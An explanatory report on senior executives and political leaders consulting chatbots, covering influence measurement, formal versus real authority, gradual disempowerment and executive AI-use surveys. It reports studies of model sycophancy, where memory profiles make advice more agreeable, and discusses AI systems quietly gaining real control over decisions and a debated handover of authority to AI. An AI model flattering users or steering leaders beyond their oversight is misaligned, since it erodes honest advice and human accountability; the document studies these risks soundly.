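# Senior executives and political leaders consulting language models on decisions

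## What it means for a leader to consult a language model

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* in an interview published on 3 August 2025 that he used chatbots "quite often", if only "for a second opinion" (Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025). The tools included ChatGPT and the French product LeChat, according to Jacobs in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*.

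Other heads of government, legislators and chief executives have described similar habits. Nobody has settled whether these habits shape consequential decisions or only provide an occasional second opinion that leaves the decision unchanged. Answering that requires precise wording, because "the prime minister uses ChatGPT" could describe anything from checking a date to letting the model make a decision.

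### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written or spoken requests. A chatbot is the product people use to interact with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a chatbot that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

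Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a large network of connected units and adjust the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. For text, the task is mostly to predict the next word. This gives the model broad information, but it is not yet a useful assistant. During post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. Part of the reward comes from human raters, so the model learns, among other things, what people like to read.

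When a leader types a question, the model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, rather than retrieving a stored one. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece, then picks one and adds it to the text. The text it starts with includes the leader's question and can also include the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, documents or search results, and notes the product has kept about the user. A change to any of these can change the answer.

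Wording is the most obvious source of variation in a model's answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) points out that even minor rephrasing can change the number a model gives or reverse its preference between two options. "Should we close the plant?" and "Should we keep the plant open?" pose the same choice, but they are different inputs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that two phrasings may activate different patterns inside the network and lead to different predictions, so a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to produce it under one of them. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured political positions shifted with the language of the questionnaire, and that rewording the items changed the size of the shifts and sometimes their direction. A leader who switches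 between English and Spanish may therefore get different advice.

Earlier conversation and stored memory are harder to notice. Many chatbots condense past exchanges into a short profile of the user and give it to the model with each new question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then compared models' personal advice with and without context from those conversations. Adding a memory profile raised the measured rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect depends on the model. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking, more than plain chat history did, and traced much of the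 increase to the step that extracts the memories.

Two ministers who type the same words into the same product may get different advice, and neither could easily find out.

### Five uses, from looking up to delegating

A consultation takes place when a leader, or an aide preparing the leader's material, asks a language model about a matter the leader will decide. Suppose a prime minister is weighing a cut in fuel duty. (The case is invented.) The model could come into it in five ways, in rising order of how much of the choice rests on it:

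1. Looking up a fact. The prime minister asks what similar cuts cost in other countries.
2. Drafting. The prime minister has settled on the cut and wants a speech announcing it.
3. Seeking a second opinion. The prime minister leans towards the cut and asks for the case against it. A second opinion is a consultation made after the leader already leans one way, to test or compare that view.
4. Asking for a recommendation. The prime minister has no firm view and asks what to do.
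5. Delegation. The prime minister lets the system's output settle the matter, with no separate human judgment.

Researchers who study automation have long used scales of this kind. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), which is about software developers, uses one with five levels. At level two, the AI suggests while the person decides and acts, and at level five, the AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement. That scale is a little coarse for heads of government, because looking things up, getting a second opinion and getting a recommendation would all be at about level two, and most of the argument about leaders is over uses within that level.

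Drafting is hard to classify because it only sometimes affects the decision. A speech for a settled policy leaves the policy unchanged, but a draft briefing that lays out three options has already excluded others. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) ranks drafting above consulting on a scale of how much control the AI has over the task. The researchers showed 121 people in the United States and Britain how three AI advisers responded to everyday dilemmas. For new tasks, participants then chose an adviser, or none, to give advice, to write a message that they would check before it went out, and to act in their place. The share of choices rejecting every adviser rose from 12% for advice to 38% for acting in the person's place. People evidently treat advice and delegation differently, at least in hypothetical tasks about jobs and family.

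In the same experiment, participants chose which adviser to ask. Their most common choice, at 40%, was the one that used the participants' own values to argue for the opposite decision, which is roughly what a second opinion is for. When participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, their choices shifted towards the adviser that agreed with both their decision and their reasons.

A minister who signs off on a model's answer without thinking has delegated the decision, regardless of who the paperwork names as the decision-maker. From outside, this can look identical to taking advice, where the minister reads the answer, thinks it through and agrees with it.

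It also matters whether the leader or an aide asks the model. A leader who asks directly knows that the answer came from a chatbot and can discount it. When an aide asks, the answer usually reaches the leader as a paragraph in a memo, mixed with the aide's own knowledge and perhaps unlabeled. The aide also words the question, and any memory profile attached to the account is the aide's. Going through an aide can help, since a competent aide will catch errors that a tired prime minister would miss. But it also means that a leader can truthfully claim never to use language models even when that day's briefing folder contains a model's output.

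### Influence as a difference

A language model's influence on a decision is the difference between what the leader decided and what they would have decided without consulting it. If a minister reads a chatbot's argument for a tariff and then signs the tariff she was going to sign anyway, she has consulted the model, but it did not influence her decision.

A leader makes each decision only once, so nobody can observe what the leader would have decided without the model. Laboratory researchers can get around this in two ways. They can record a person's judgment before showing the advice and see whether it changes, or they can compare people who receive advice with similar people who do not. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used the first method. Without that first judgment, a match between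 the person and the AI may mean only that they already agreed. But a head of government rarely writes down a first answer before consulting a chatbot, and no comparable leader faces the same decision without advice.

Still, breaking influence into parts makes it easier to see what evidence would be needed. For decisions that change, the count is:

decisions changed = decisions taken × share consulted on × share where the advice differs from the leader's leaning × share where the leader then moves

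Each share applies only to what is left after the one before it. With invented numbers, take a leader who makes 200 decisions a year and consults a model on 30% of them, which is 60. The advice differs from the leader's leaning in 25% of those, or 15. The leader moves in 40% of those 15:

200 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 6 decisions a year

Now suppose the model's advice differs from what the leader already thinks in only 5% of cases. The result drops to 1.2 changed decisions a year, even though the leader still consults the model somewhat more than once a week. A headline about how often somebody opens ChatGPT therefore doesn't show how much it changes their decisions.

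*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions a person switched to match the system, divided by the number on which the two first disagreed. The agreement fraction, which divides all matching decisions by all decisions, is a poor substitute because a leader who agreed with the model from the start would score 100% without changing any decisions.

The last two shares have been measured, though not for leaders. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin lesions, hotel reviews and deepfake videos. Person and AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. People adopted the differing advice 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they took a little under 30% of the advice that contradicted them. Applied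 to the invented leader's 60 consultations, those rates give just under six changed decisions. This is close to the invented figure, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support it. Most of the systems were classifiers that gave a verdict on a narrow question without any information about the person's view, whereas a leader has often just told the chatbot what they think.

The last share can also vary with the setting. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from several AI systems at once. In one task, participants switched in 88% of initial disagreements when the systems all agreed, and in as few as 30% when the systems were split. A leader who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's may therefore feel more pressure to change their mind if the two agree.

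### What the count leaves out

Changing a decision is one of three effects a consultation can have. Another is hardening it, by making the leader surer of a choice already made. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people whose first answer matched the AI's suggestion switched in just 6 of 375 cases, so agreeing advice had almost no effect on which answer they gave. But participants' confidence changed depending on whether the AI had agreed with them. A prime minister who goes from fairly sure to very sure makes the same announcement that afternoon, but declines to reconsider when the first bad figures arrive three months later.

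The third effect is that a model can supply the means to carry out a leader's plan, which can change what happens without the model contradicting the leader. For example, a mayor wants to reorganise the city's bus contracts but has nobody free to write the tender. A chatbot produces the tender, a timetable and answers to the likely objections, and a plan that would otherwise have been dropped goes ahead.

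Hardening a decision and supplying the means to carry it out can both be influence in the full sense, because without the consultation the leader might have backed down or never started. The formula counts both as zero. It can also overstate influence, because leaders change their minds for many reasons in the days after a consultation, and the last share should include only the changes that would not have happened anyway. The formula also gives every decision the same weight, though one altered decision to send troops matters more than six altered appointments to a museum board. And a yes-or-no count is poorly suited to partial changes, such as a budget figure that moves part of the way towards the advice.

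### Which evidence bears on which term

Researchers could count the decisions a leader takes from cabinet minutes and diaries, without any AI research. Surveys and usage data are only loose evidence of the share of those decisions on which the leader consults a model, because surveys mostly count people and usage logs count messages. Politicians' public statements are also evidence about that share. They confirm that consultation happens and sometimes show which of the five uses it was, though only as the politician chose to describe it.

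Disclosed conversations are the most direct evidence of the share of advice that differs from the leader's leaning, because a reader can see what the leader seemed to want and what the model replied. They may also show a model hardening a leader's view or supplying the means to act on it. Tests of models as advisers provide evidence about the same share by measuring how readily a model changes its answer to suit the person asking. AI systems with a formal seat on a board or in a cabinet are a test of delegation. The share of decisions delegated would be 100% by definition if the system's output really did settle the matter. Arguments from theory give reasons to expect a share to be large or small, but no values.

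Experiments on people give the best measurements of whether a person changes their mind after consulting a model, but the participants are seldom leaders. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay users or crowd workers.

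## How advice could become influence, and why it might not

A leader who consults a language model still formally approves each decision, but people disagree about how much the model will influence it. Some expect the model to quietly come to shape which facts, options and arguments reach the leader, so that its advice largely determines what the leader approves. Others expect leaders to use it occasionally for a second opinion, which will come late, compete with many others and be easy to ignore. Each view rests on several premises, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

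### Choosing what the leader sees

Most research on advice to leaders concerns human advisers. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" (quoted in Mallinson's 2024 lecture slides on agenda-setting). Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, credits Schattschneider, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz with drawing attention to the related strategy of controlling politics by keeping issues off the agenda.

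Suppose the invented prime minister from the fuel-duty example starts with no view and asks a chatbot how to help households with fuel costs. It lists a duty cut, a rebate, a price cap and cheaper buses. The prime minister argues over the list with officials for a week and picks the rebate. Nobody raises a payment for rural drivers, because it was not on the list. None of this would count under the influence formula, because the prime minister had no leaning for the advice to contradict.

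Human advisers do seem to have this sort of power. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) draws on records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It estimates each of the 1,134 participants' hawkishness, or readiness to use force, by comparing their biographies with those of foreign-policy figures who had answered surveys. An adviser at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72% more likely to recommend conflict than one at the 20th. The predicted number of hostile decisions was more than six times as high for the most hawkish group of speakers as for the least hawkish. The presidents' own estimated hawkishness had no clear relation to what they decided.

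Those advisers were not randomly assigned, though the researchers adjusted for the administration, the topic and the state of the world. The result about presidents is the less certain one because the data cover only eight of them.

Jost and colleagues divide an adviser's counsel into supplying information, framing the problem and recommending a policy. The first two are easy to overlook. In the mid-1960s, telegrams from US ambassadors ran to 400,000 words a day, so someone had to choose what the president would read. Someone also had to decide whether to describe the Korean conflict of 1950 as a civil war or as communist aggression, and much of the response depended on that description. A chatbot that condenses a long report into one page also selects information and frames the problem, even if the leader didn't ask for a recommendation.

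A language model is less able than a hawkish general to press the same cause at every meeting, because its leanings can shift with the wording or language of the question and it gives advice only when asked. A leader can also ask it for ten more options, or for the one officials would like least, without offending anyone. The argument that a model sets the agenda therefore applies only to leaders who accept its first list. If officials were the ones leaving options out, the model widens the choice.

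### Keeping the right to decide and losing the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a boss can keep the right to decide while someone else effectively makes the decision. It calls the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. In the model, a boss and a subordinate must pick one of several projects, and both study them. The boss learns the projects' value with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort.

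If the boss has learned the values, she picks her favourite. If she has not and the subordinate has, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blind would be worse. The boss's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

where B is the value of her best project and α is the fraction of that value she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

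The same model can be applied to a chatbot in the subordinate's place, here with invented numbers. A chief executive studies a question properly 30% of the time (E = 0.3), and the chatbot finds a good answer 90% of the time (e = 0.9). Her own best choice is worth 100 (B = 100), and the chatbot's suggestions are worth 90% of that (α = 0.9). The chatbot effectively decides in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases, and her payoff, before subtracting the effort of studying, is 30 + 56.7 = 86.7. A year later she is busier and studies only 10% of questions. The chatbot now effectively decides in 81% of cases, and her payoff is 10 + 72.9 = 82.9.

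She has cut her homework by two-thirds and lost less than four points in a hundred. That seems worthwhile to her, and it would to a board that judged her by results. This part of the quiet-influence argument therefore gets stronger as the model improves, because a leader who keeps getting good answers has less and less reason to check them. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency raise a subordinate's real authority. Those are also the conditions in which a chatbot that answers in seconds, even late at night, is most useful.

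The same model also provides a reason why leaders might never give a chatbot the formal right to decide. A boss sometimes gives a subordinate that right because the subordinate will then work harder. A chatbot doesn't need that incentive, so the leader loses nothing by keeping formal authority, though real authority can still shift to the chatbot.

But the leader may have had little real authority to lose. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president has real control over only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Before chatbots existed, ministers were already approving officials' memos after only half reading them. If a minister now uses a chatbot to find the weak points in such a memo, she becomes better informed, E goes up, and she gains control from the officials. The chatbot acts as her own research help if she uses it to question the memo, and as the subordinate if she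 uses it to avoid reading it.

### A private adviser that many leaders share

When a minister asks an official a question, the official learns what is on her mind and may object, remember the exchange or mention it to a colleague. Jost and colleagues note that human advisers can also coerce a leader by threatening to protest in public. When a leader asks a chatbot, no colleague knows about it, so nobody can say that the figure in the speech came from a chatbot and is wrong. The leader also decides how much to reveal later. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that President Donald Trump acknowledged using AI and then declined to say how.

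Consulting a model privately has some benefits. A new finance minister can ask what a bond yield is without the department hearing about it, and may then ask officials better questions. Large decisions still have to pass through people who draft, fund and carry them out, and those people will want reasons. A chat with a model also usually leaves a written log, unlike an informal conversation with an adviser.

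A few companies provide the main chatbots, so a slant or a gap in one product can reach many governments and boardrooms at once, including both sides of the same argument. In the presidential records, hawks talked more about violence and threats, and doves more about diplomacy. The expected share of diplomatic vocabulary was lower for the most hawkish speaker than for the least hawkish, by about 73% of the average share. A president with both kinds of adviser in the room heard both cases. Political scientists have long advised presidents to arrange for this by giving rival advisers comparable staff and information. If the hawk and the dove prepare with the same chatbot, the president may hear fewer independent views from the same number of advisers.

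Leaders already read the same news agencies, international forecasts and reports from a handful of consultancies. A hawk and a dove will also ask different questions, and a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the question. The argument therefore requires evidence that answers stay similar even when people ask different questions, which is a stricter requirement than similar answers to identical questions.

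### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from one leader to whole societies. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems replace human labour and thought in these roles, institutions depend less on people, and people have less control over them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, as long as companies, governments and individuals each follow their own incentives.

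In the milder form, which they call relative disempowerment, elections and parliaments continue. Politicians "ostensibly make the decisions", but they increasingly ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is. Humans "nominally maintain sovereignty", so they again have formal authority without real authority, this time across a whole state. Officials may need more AI to review the systems' work, and an oversight board can keep meeting without exercising much control.

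Two of the pressures they describe, competition and what they call anticipatory disinvestment, apply directly to senior executives and political leaders. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Anticipatory disinvestment begins when people expect AI to take over a task. They then have less reason to train humans to do it, and the resulting shortage of trained humans makes the AI harder to do without.

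If a leader's chief of staff expects next year's model to write the briefings, they might not hire a junior analyst. Some years later, the office could have no senior staff who learned to write briefings, and so nobody who can easily tell a bad one from a good one. The leader's own judgment might also decline, if forming a first view before asking a model is a skill that needs practice.

Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possibility and propose ways to detect it, such as tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of this scenario and a related one.

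Consulting a chatbot also doesn't by itself lead to the outcome they fear, in which people lose their hold on the state because it no longer needs their taxes, labour and cooperation. A prime minister who asks ChatGPT about tariffs still needs all three, and still has to win the next election. Advice could become more dangerous in a state that had already stopped depending on its people.

The claim about judgment is also open to doubt. Jost and colleagues describe research in which leaders rely more on vivid first-hand experience than on the abstract intelligence their staff provide. Someone who reaches office at 55 has had decades to form political instincts, and a few years of consulting chatbots may not harm them much. This argument applies less to politicians who have used chatbots since school.

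A leader who loses an analyst still needs human advisers, because they provide political cover, public legitimacy and company under stress as well as analysis. A chatbot cannot replace a party colleague who brings forty votes, for example.

### Why a leader might stay in charge

Advice from a language model may have little influence because leaders often ask for it after they have made up their minds. Sweden's Kristersson spoke of second opinions. According to Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that Gemini was for checking legal facts and not for deciding how to govern. Leaders who have already decided can ignore a chatbot, as they do human advisers. Jost and colleagues accept that a leader sometimes knows both what to do and how to do it, and that no deliberation will then change the plan. They recall that President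 Lyndon Johnson shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965, after Humphrey had opposed escalation.

However, these descriptions come from the leaders themselves, who have good reason to play down the model's role. Asking a model late in the process can still make a leader more committed to a decision. If Johnson had been able to ask a chatbot for the case for escalation, he would have had a fluent written argument against Humphrey within a minute.

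Leaders also hear from many other people. Jost and colleagues found some form of debate in 64% of the presidential meetings they sampled. In a later chapter, *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) point out that leaders depend on advisers but also design procedures to regulate the advisers' influence. Leaders could do the same with chatbots, for instance by requiring staff to label any passage a model wrote, or by asking officials for their views first.

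Having many overseers can weaken oversight. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, when several superiors share the benefit of a check, each has less reason to carry it out, and the subordinate's real authority grows. On a board of twelve, each director can assume that another has gone through the figures. Rivals can also contest only what they have heard about, and a private consultation may never come up at the meeting.

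Leaders have a reason to check a language model's advice because they must answer for the result. A prime minister cannot tell parliament that a chatbot chose the budget, nor can a chief executive give shareholders that excuse for an acquisition. This accountability works best where mistakes show quickly and voters or owners can trace them. Elsewhere, people who judge leaders by results reward them for following good advice just as much as for thinking independently. When the invented chief executive gave up most of her homework, she lost less than four points, which few boards would notice.

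Defenders of the practice also compare chatbots with encyclopedias and management consultants, which leaders have used for generations without anyone concluding that the consultants govern. The comparison is partly fair, but an encyclopedia gives every reader the same entry, and a consultancy leaves a signed report and an invoice, so others can find out who advised what. A chatbot fits its answer to the person asking, and usually no third party knows about it. The presidential records also suggest that advisers can have a large effect on decisions without ruling anyone, so if chatbots turn out to be like other advisers, that would support the case for influence as much as the case against it.

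### A test that looks at the institutions

After the South Korean episode, a journalist asked Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI ethics and governance, how to tell whether a president using an AI assistant is still in control or is merely endorsing the machine's conclusion. Bryson replied that the problem arises for anyone, but that the more powerful people are, the more it matters that "they are immersed in a network that holds that power to account". Bryson saw "no simple way to surveil for good use" (*Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, 2026).

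This test is practical because anyone can see whether there are courts, an opposition and a press that can force a president to explain and reverse a decision, while nobody can inspect the president's reasoning. It also separates cases that look alike. A prime minister who needs a majority for every bill and a founder who controls most of the voting shares and picks the board could type the same question into the same chatbot, but the prime minister's mistake would meet resistance that the founder's might not.

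People in the network can correct the advice only if they know about it, and Bryson's other answers partly address this. One is that leaders should say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check the sources. The sources a chatbot lists may not be the material that produced its answer, but people can still check whether they support the claim. When an answer isn't easy to find, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, as one might ask people from different academic backgrounds. Bryson adds that leaders making sensitive decisions must also consider cybersecurity and espionage, which are risks even when the advice is excellent.

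Bryson's test is whether others can catch and correct a bad decision. It doesn't measure how much the model contributed to that decision. A leader in a strong network could follow a chatbot's advice on almost every decision and still face a parliament able to overturn those decisions.

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued over a much larger transfer of control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted the reply of Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible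 idea", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. When a head of government consults a model, the model neither governs nor completes a task, but it may still affect what the government does. All three executives could therefore oppose handing control to AI and still disagree about whether a prime minister should ask a chatbot which tariff to impose.

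### What each reading predicts

Both readings are consistent with advice rarely reversing a decision openly. Reversals will be rare if a model shapes the options before the leader has a view, and also if the leader asks late and ignores the answer. Failure to disclose chatbot use is ambiguous too, because a leader may keep quiet out of embarrassment or because the use seemed too trivial to mention. The readings differ more on whether leaders check the model's answers and what happens to the advice they get from people.

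| | Quiet influence | Occasional second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| How often advice reverses a decision | Seldom in the open; the leader's first view increasingly resembles the model's answer | Seldom; the leader usually keeps the view held before asking |
| Whether leaders check the advice | Less and less, especially when busy or after a run of good answers | Usually, against staff, documents or other sources |
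| Whether human advice declines | Yes; leaders put fewer questions to staff, and offices hire fewer analysts | No; briefings and arguments with colleagues continue as before |
| Whether leaders disclose the use | Rarely in full; details emerge through leaks, lawsuits or slips | Readily when somebody asks, though many never think to mention it |

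## What surveys and usage data say about executives

Published surveys differ widely on how many executives use AI, how often and for what. In one company's survey, about one in six top executives actively use AI in strategic decisions. In another's, 62% of British business leaders use it for most of their decisions.

Most of these surveys ask about "AI", which can include older machine learning, such as sales forecasting software, as well as language models.

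### About an hour and a half a week

The most reliable figures come from three central banks and a university, none of which sells AI products. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Asked how much they personally used AI in a typical working week, 28% said not at all, 41% said up to an hour, 24% said one to five hours, and 7% said more than five hours.

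Average use was about 1.5 hours a week, though this figure depends on how many hours the researchers assigned to each answer. Country averages ranged only from 1.4 hours in Britain and Germany to 1.7 in the United States. In the American and British data, chief executives used AI more than finance chiefs and other senior managers did. Use is rising quickly, so the average is probably higher now. In Britain, where the Bank of England had asked the same question in early 2025, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

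An hour and a half of AI use a week is enough for many short consultations. Over 46 working weeks, it gives the invented leader, who makes 200 decisions a year and consults a model on 60 of them, 69 hours with AI. Suppose three-quarters of that time goes on emails and summaries. The remaining 17 hours allow about 17 minutes per consultation, which is long enough to ask a question, read the answer and challenge it. Most executives use AI less than the average, however, and half an hour a week would allow under six minutes per consultation. The survey makes it unlikely that most executives use AI all day, but they could still have time to ask it a quick question before many of their decisions.

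None of the large surveys measures how much AI output reaches executives through their staff. Richard Goff, chief procurement officer of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, described AI as "something we use individually or through our support teams" in an interview for a consultancy's report.

### One survey, three possible headlines

The one-in-six figure comes from the Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026). Capgemini is a consultancy that sells AI services. In August and September 2025 its institute surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, at organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion. It asked whether they used AI tools in their role "to support or inform strategic, C-level decision-making", which meant choices such as entering a market or buying a company.

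Of the respondents, 17% said they used AI actively, which the institute defined as using it at several stages of strategic decisions as standard practice. Another 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, 31% were experimenting, and 9% were interested but unclear about how to use it. Among the chief executives, 17% were active users, 37% selective users and 41% experimenters. The sample included only 100 chief executives, so the two larger figures could be off by nearly ten points.

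A headline could therefore report 17%, 59% or 90% from the same question, depending on whether it counts selective users and experimenters. The institute itself summarizes the result as "more than half". When it asked separately which type of AI executives used for decisions about strategic direction, only 8% reported no AI involvement. That nearly matches the 9% who had yet to find a use for AI, so most of the experimenters seem to have counted themselves as users.

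The institute's definition of AI includes traditional machine learning. One of its examples is a finance chief who watches a dashboard that predicts quarterly earnings, and who may never have used a chatbot. The type of AI executives used varied by decision. For financial investments, 76% of executives used traditional AI and 28% used generative or agentic AI, the category that includes chatbots. For strategic direction, the figures were 43% and 75%. Language models therefore probably account for much of the strategic use, but the 17% figure doesn't measure how many executives consult one.

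### Where the 62% comes from

The highest figure for decisions comes from a survey of 200 British owners, founders, managing directors and other top executives. The market research agency 3Gem ran the survey in the second half of 2025 for Confluent, an IBM company that sells software for moving live business data between systems.

Systems Digest's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI* carries the press release, which reports that 62% of leaders "use AI to make the majority of their decisions". Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, the company's page for the full report, gives the same figure for leaders who "use AI to make their decisions", omitting "the majority of". Someone who uses AI for one decision in ten could agree with the second statement but not the first. Neither page gives the survey question 3Gem asked.

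The description of a second figure from the survey has changed in retelling. According to the press release, 46% of leaders "rely more on AI than their colleagues' advice". aivancity's *Study*, a later summary, reports that they consult AI more often than they consult colleagues. The two claims differ, because a leader can ask a chatbot ten small questions a day and still give more weight to one conversation with the finance director.

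The central-bank data make it hard to believe that 62% of all leaders use AI for most of their decisions. Yotzov and colleagues found that, at about the same time, a quarter of senior executives in Britain didn't personally use AI at all. If that is right, more than four in five of those who did use AI would have to use it for most of their decisions to reach 62%. The samples differ, and Confluent's respondents may have counted AI that runs inside company dashboards. If they did, the figure is a poor guide to how often leaders consult chatbots.

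Of the same 200 people, 59% said they frequently relied on gut feel for important decisions, according to Systems Digest's *Three in five businesses rely on 'gut feel' for strategic decision-making*, a second release from the survey. This is compatible with the 62%, since a leader can ask a chatbot and then go with instinct, but it suggests that "use AI to make" covers many decisions that AI didn't settle.

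In a vendor's survey of 200 leaders, 65% said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI, which is what the quiet-influence view predicts. A vendor survey of this size is weak evidence, but few of the other surveys included a comparable question.

### What executives do when AI disagrees with them

The last share in the influence formula is how often a leader changes position after contrary advice. Three of the sponsors asked a similar question and got 1%, 44% and 70%.

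*New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), a release from the business-software company SAP, reports that AI insights would lead 44% of the executives polled to override a decision they had already planned to make. Wakefield Research conducted the poll for SAP, apparently in December 2024, among 300 top executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The executives were predicting their own behaviour. The figure is also a share of executives rather than decisions, so someone who expects to defer to AI in one of every twenty disagreements could truthfully say yes.

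Capgemini's institute asked executives how they tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgment. Only 1% said they follow the AI's recommendation, and 16% said they override it. Another 39% explain their reasoning to the AI and work towards a better decision with it, 27% take the disagreement to their team, and 17% have the AI redo the analysis or produce a new recommendation. Any of these last three responses could end with the executive adopting the AI's view, so the 1% figure doesn't show near-total resistance to AI advice.

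When an executive and a chatbot disagree, the chatbot could end up adopting the executive's view. An executive who responds by explaining their reasoning gives the chatbot a position to agree with. If the chatbot is sycophantic, its second answer may depend more on that explanation than on the merits of the case.

In Confluent's survey, 70% of British leaders second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with AI recommendations, but that doesn't mean they change their decisions. One executive could belong to all the larger groups by doubting a plan after the AI objects, reviewing it with the AI, and occasionally dropping it. None of the three surveys shows how often executives changed their decisions when they disagreed with the AI. The experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled did measure this, but the participants weren't executives.

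### More trusted than whom?

SAP's most repeated figure is that 74% of executives have more confidence in AI than in people they know. SAP's press release describes those people as "family and friends", while its infographic for the same survey, *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), says "colleagues and friends" and specifies business advice. Fortune (2025) and eWeek both reported "colleagues or friends", and eWeek added that the figure was 85% for board members and 58% for other executives.

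SAP's 74% figure can't support a claim that executives prefer AI to their professional advisers, because SAP published no question text in either document. For an executive considering an acquisition, trusting a chatbot over the head of acquisitions would be a much bigger change than trusting it over a relative.

The infographic also overstates the survey's precision. It gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, which would require about 1,000 respondents. With the survey's 300 respondents, the standard formula gives 5.7 points, so the true figure behind the reported 44% could be from about 38% to 50%, even if the sample was random.

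### Delegation, in principle

SAP's survey also found that 38% of executives would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. That would be delegation, but "business decisions" could mean anything from reordering packaging to closing a factory. When Capgemini's institute asked executives what role they expected AI to play in their own top-level decisions one to three years later, only 1% expected it mainly to decide autonomously.

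In IBM's annual survey of chief executives, 64% said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions "based on AI-generated input". IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) draws on 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 countries and territories, whom IBM surveyed with Oxford Economics between February and April 2026. "Input" is a broad term that might mean one chart among fifty, and the headline points of the press release, IBM (2026), use the milder phrase "help inform". The 64% figure also measures comfort, so it doesn't show how many executives make decisions this way.

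IBM's report presents the 64% as a major change of mind since 2025, when 62% of chief executives thought generative AI too risky for their core business functions. But the two questions are about different things, so the figures don't establish a shift. A chief executive can read an AI-written market analysis while refusing to let AI run the payment system.

The chief executives in the study estimated that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention. The report's examples are pricing updates, stock allocation and the rerouting of shipments, which chief executives seldom handle themselves. An older IBM figure still circulates but is now mainly of historical interest. UNLEASH reported, from a study of 3,000 business leaders, that 43% of chief executives were already using generative AI for decision-making.

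In the same spring as IBM's survey, the consultancy EY surveyed corporate leaders in charge of growth and found that 34% or fewer currently trusted AI output for key growth decisions (EY, 2026). This is much lower than IBM's figure, but EY's question was stricter, since an executive could easily be comfortable with AI input without trusting AI output.

### Searching and summarising

Executive use looks more ordinary in surveys that ask about specific tasks. General Assembly's *Lead the AI evolution* (2026) covers more than 500 senior leaders in the United States and Britain. General Assembly sells training, and its partner in the survey, EZRA, sells coaching. Of the leaders surveyed, 69% used AI to search for information, 68% to summarise content and 58% to draft emails. Fewer used it for financial modelling (28%) or for scenario planning (27%), working through what might happen under different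 conditions.

The sample includes vice presidents and directors, in the American sense of senior managers below the top executives, so some of them brief the top executive rather than decide. The finding is still relevant because the top executive may read their summaries.
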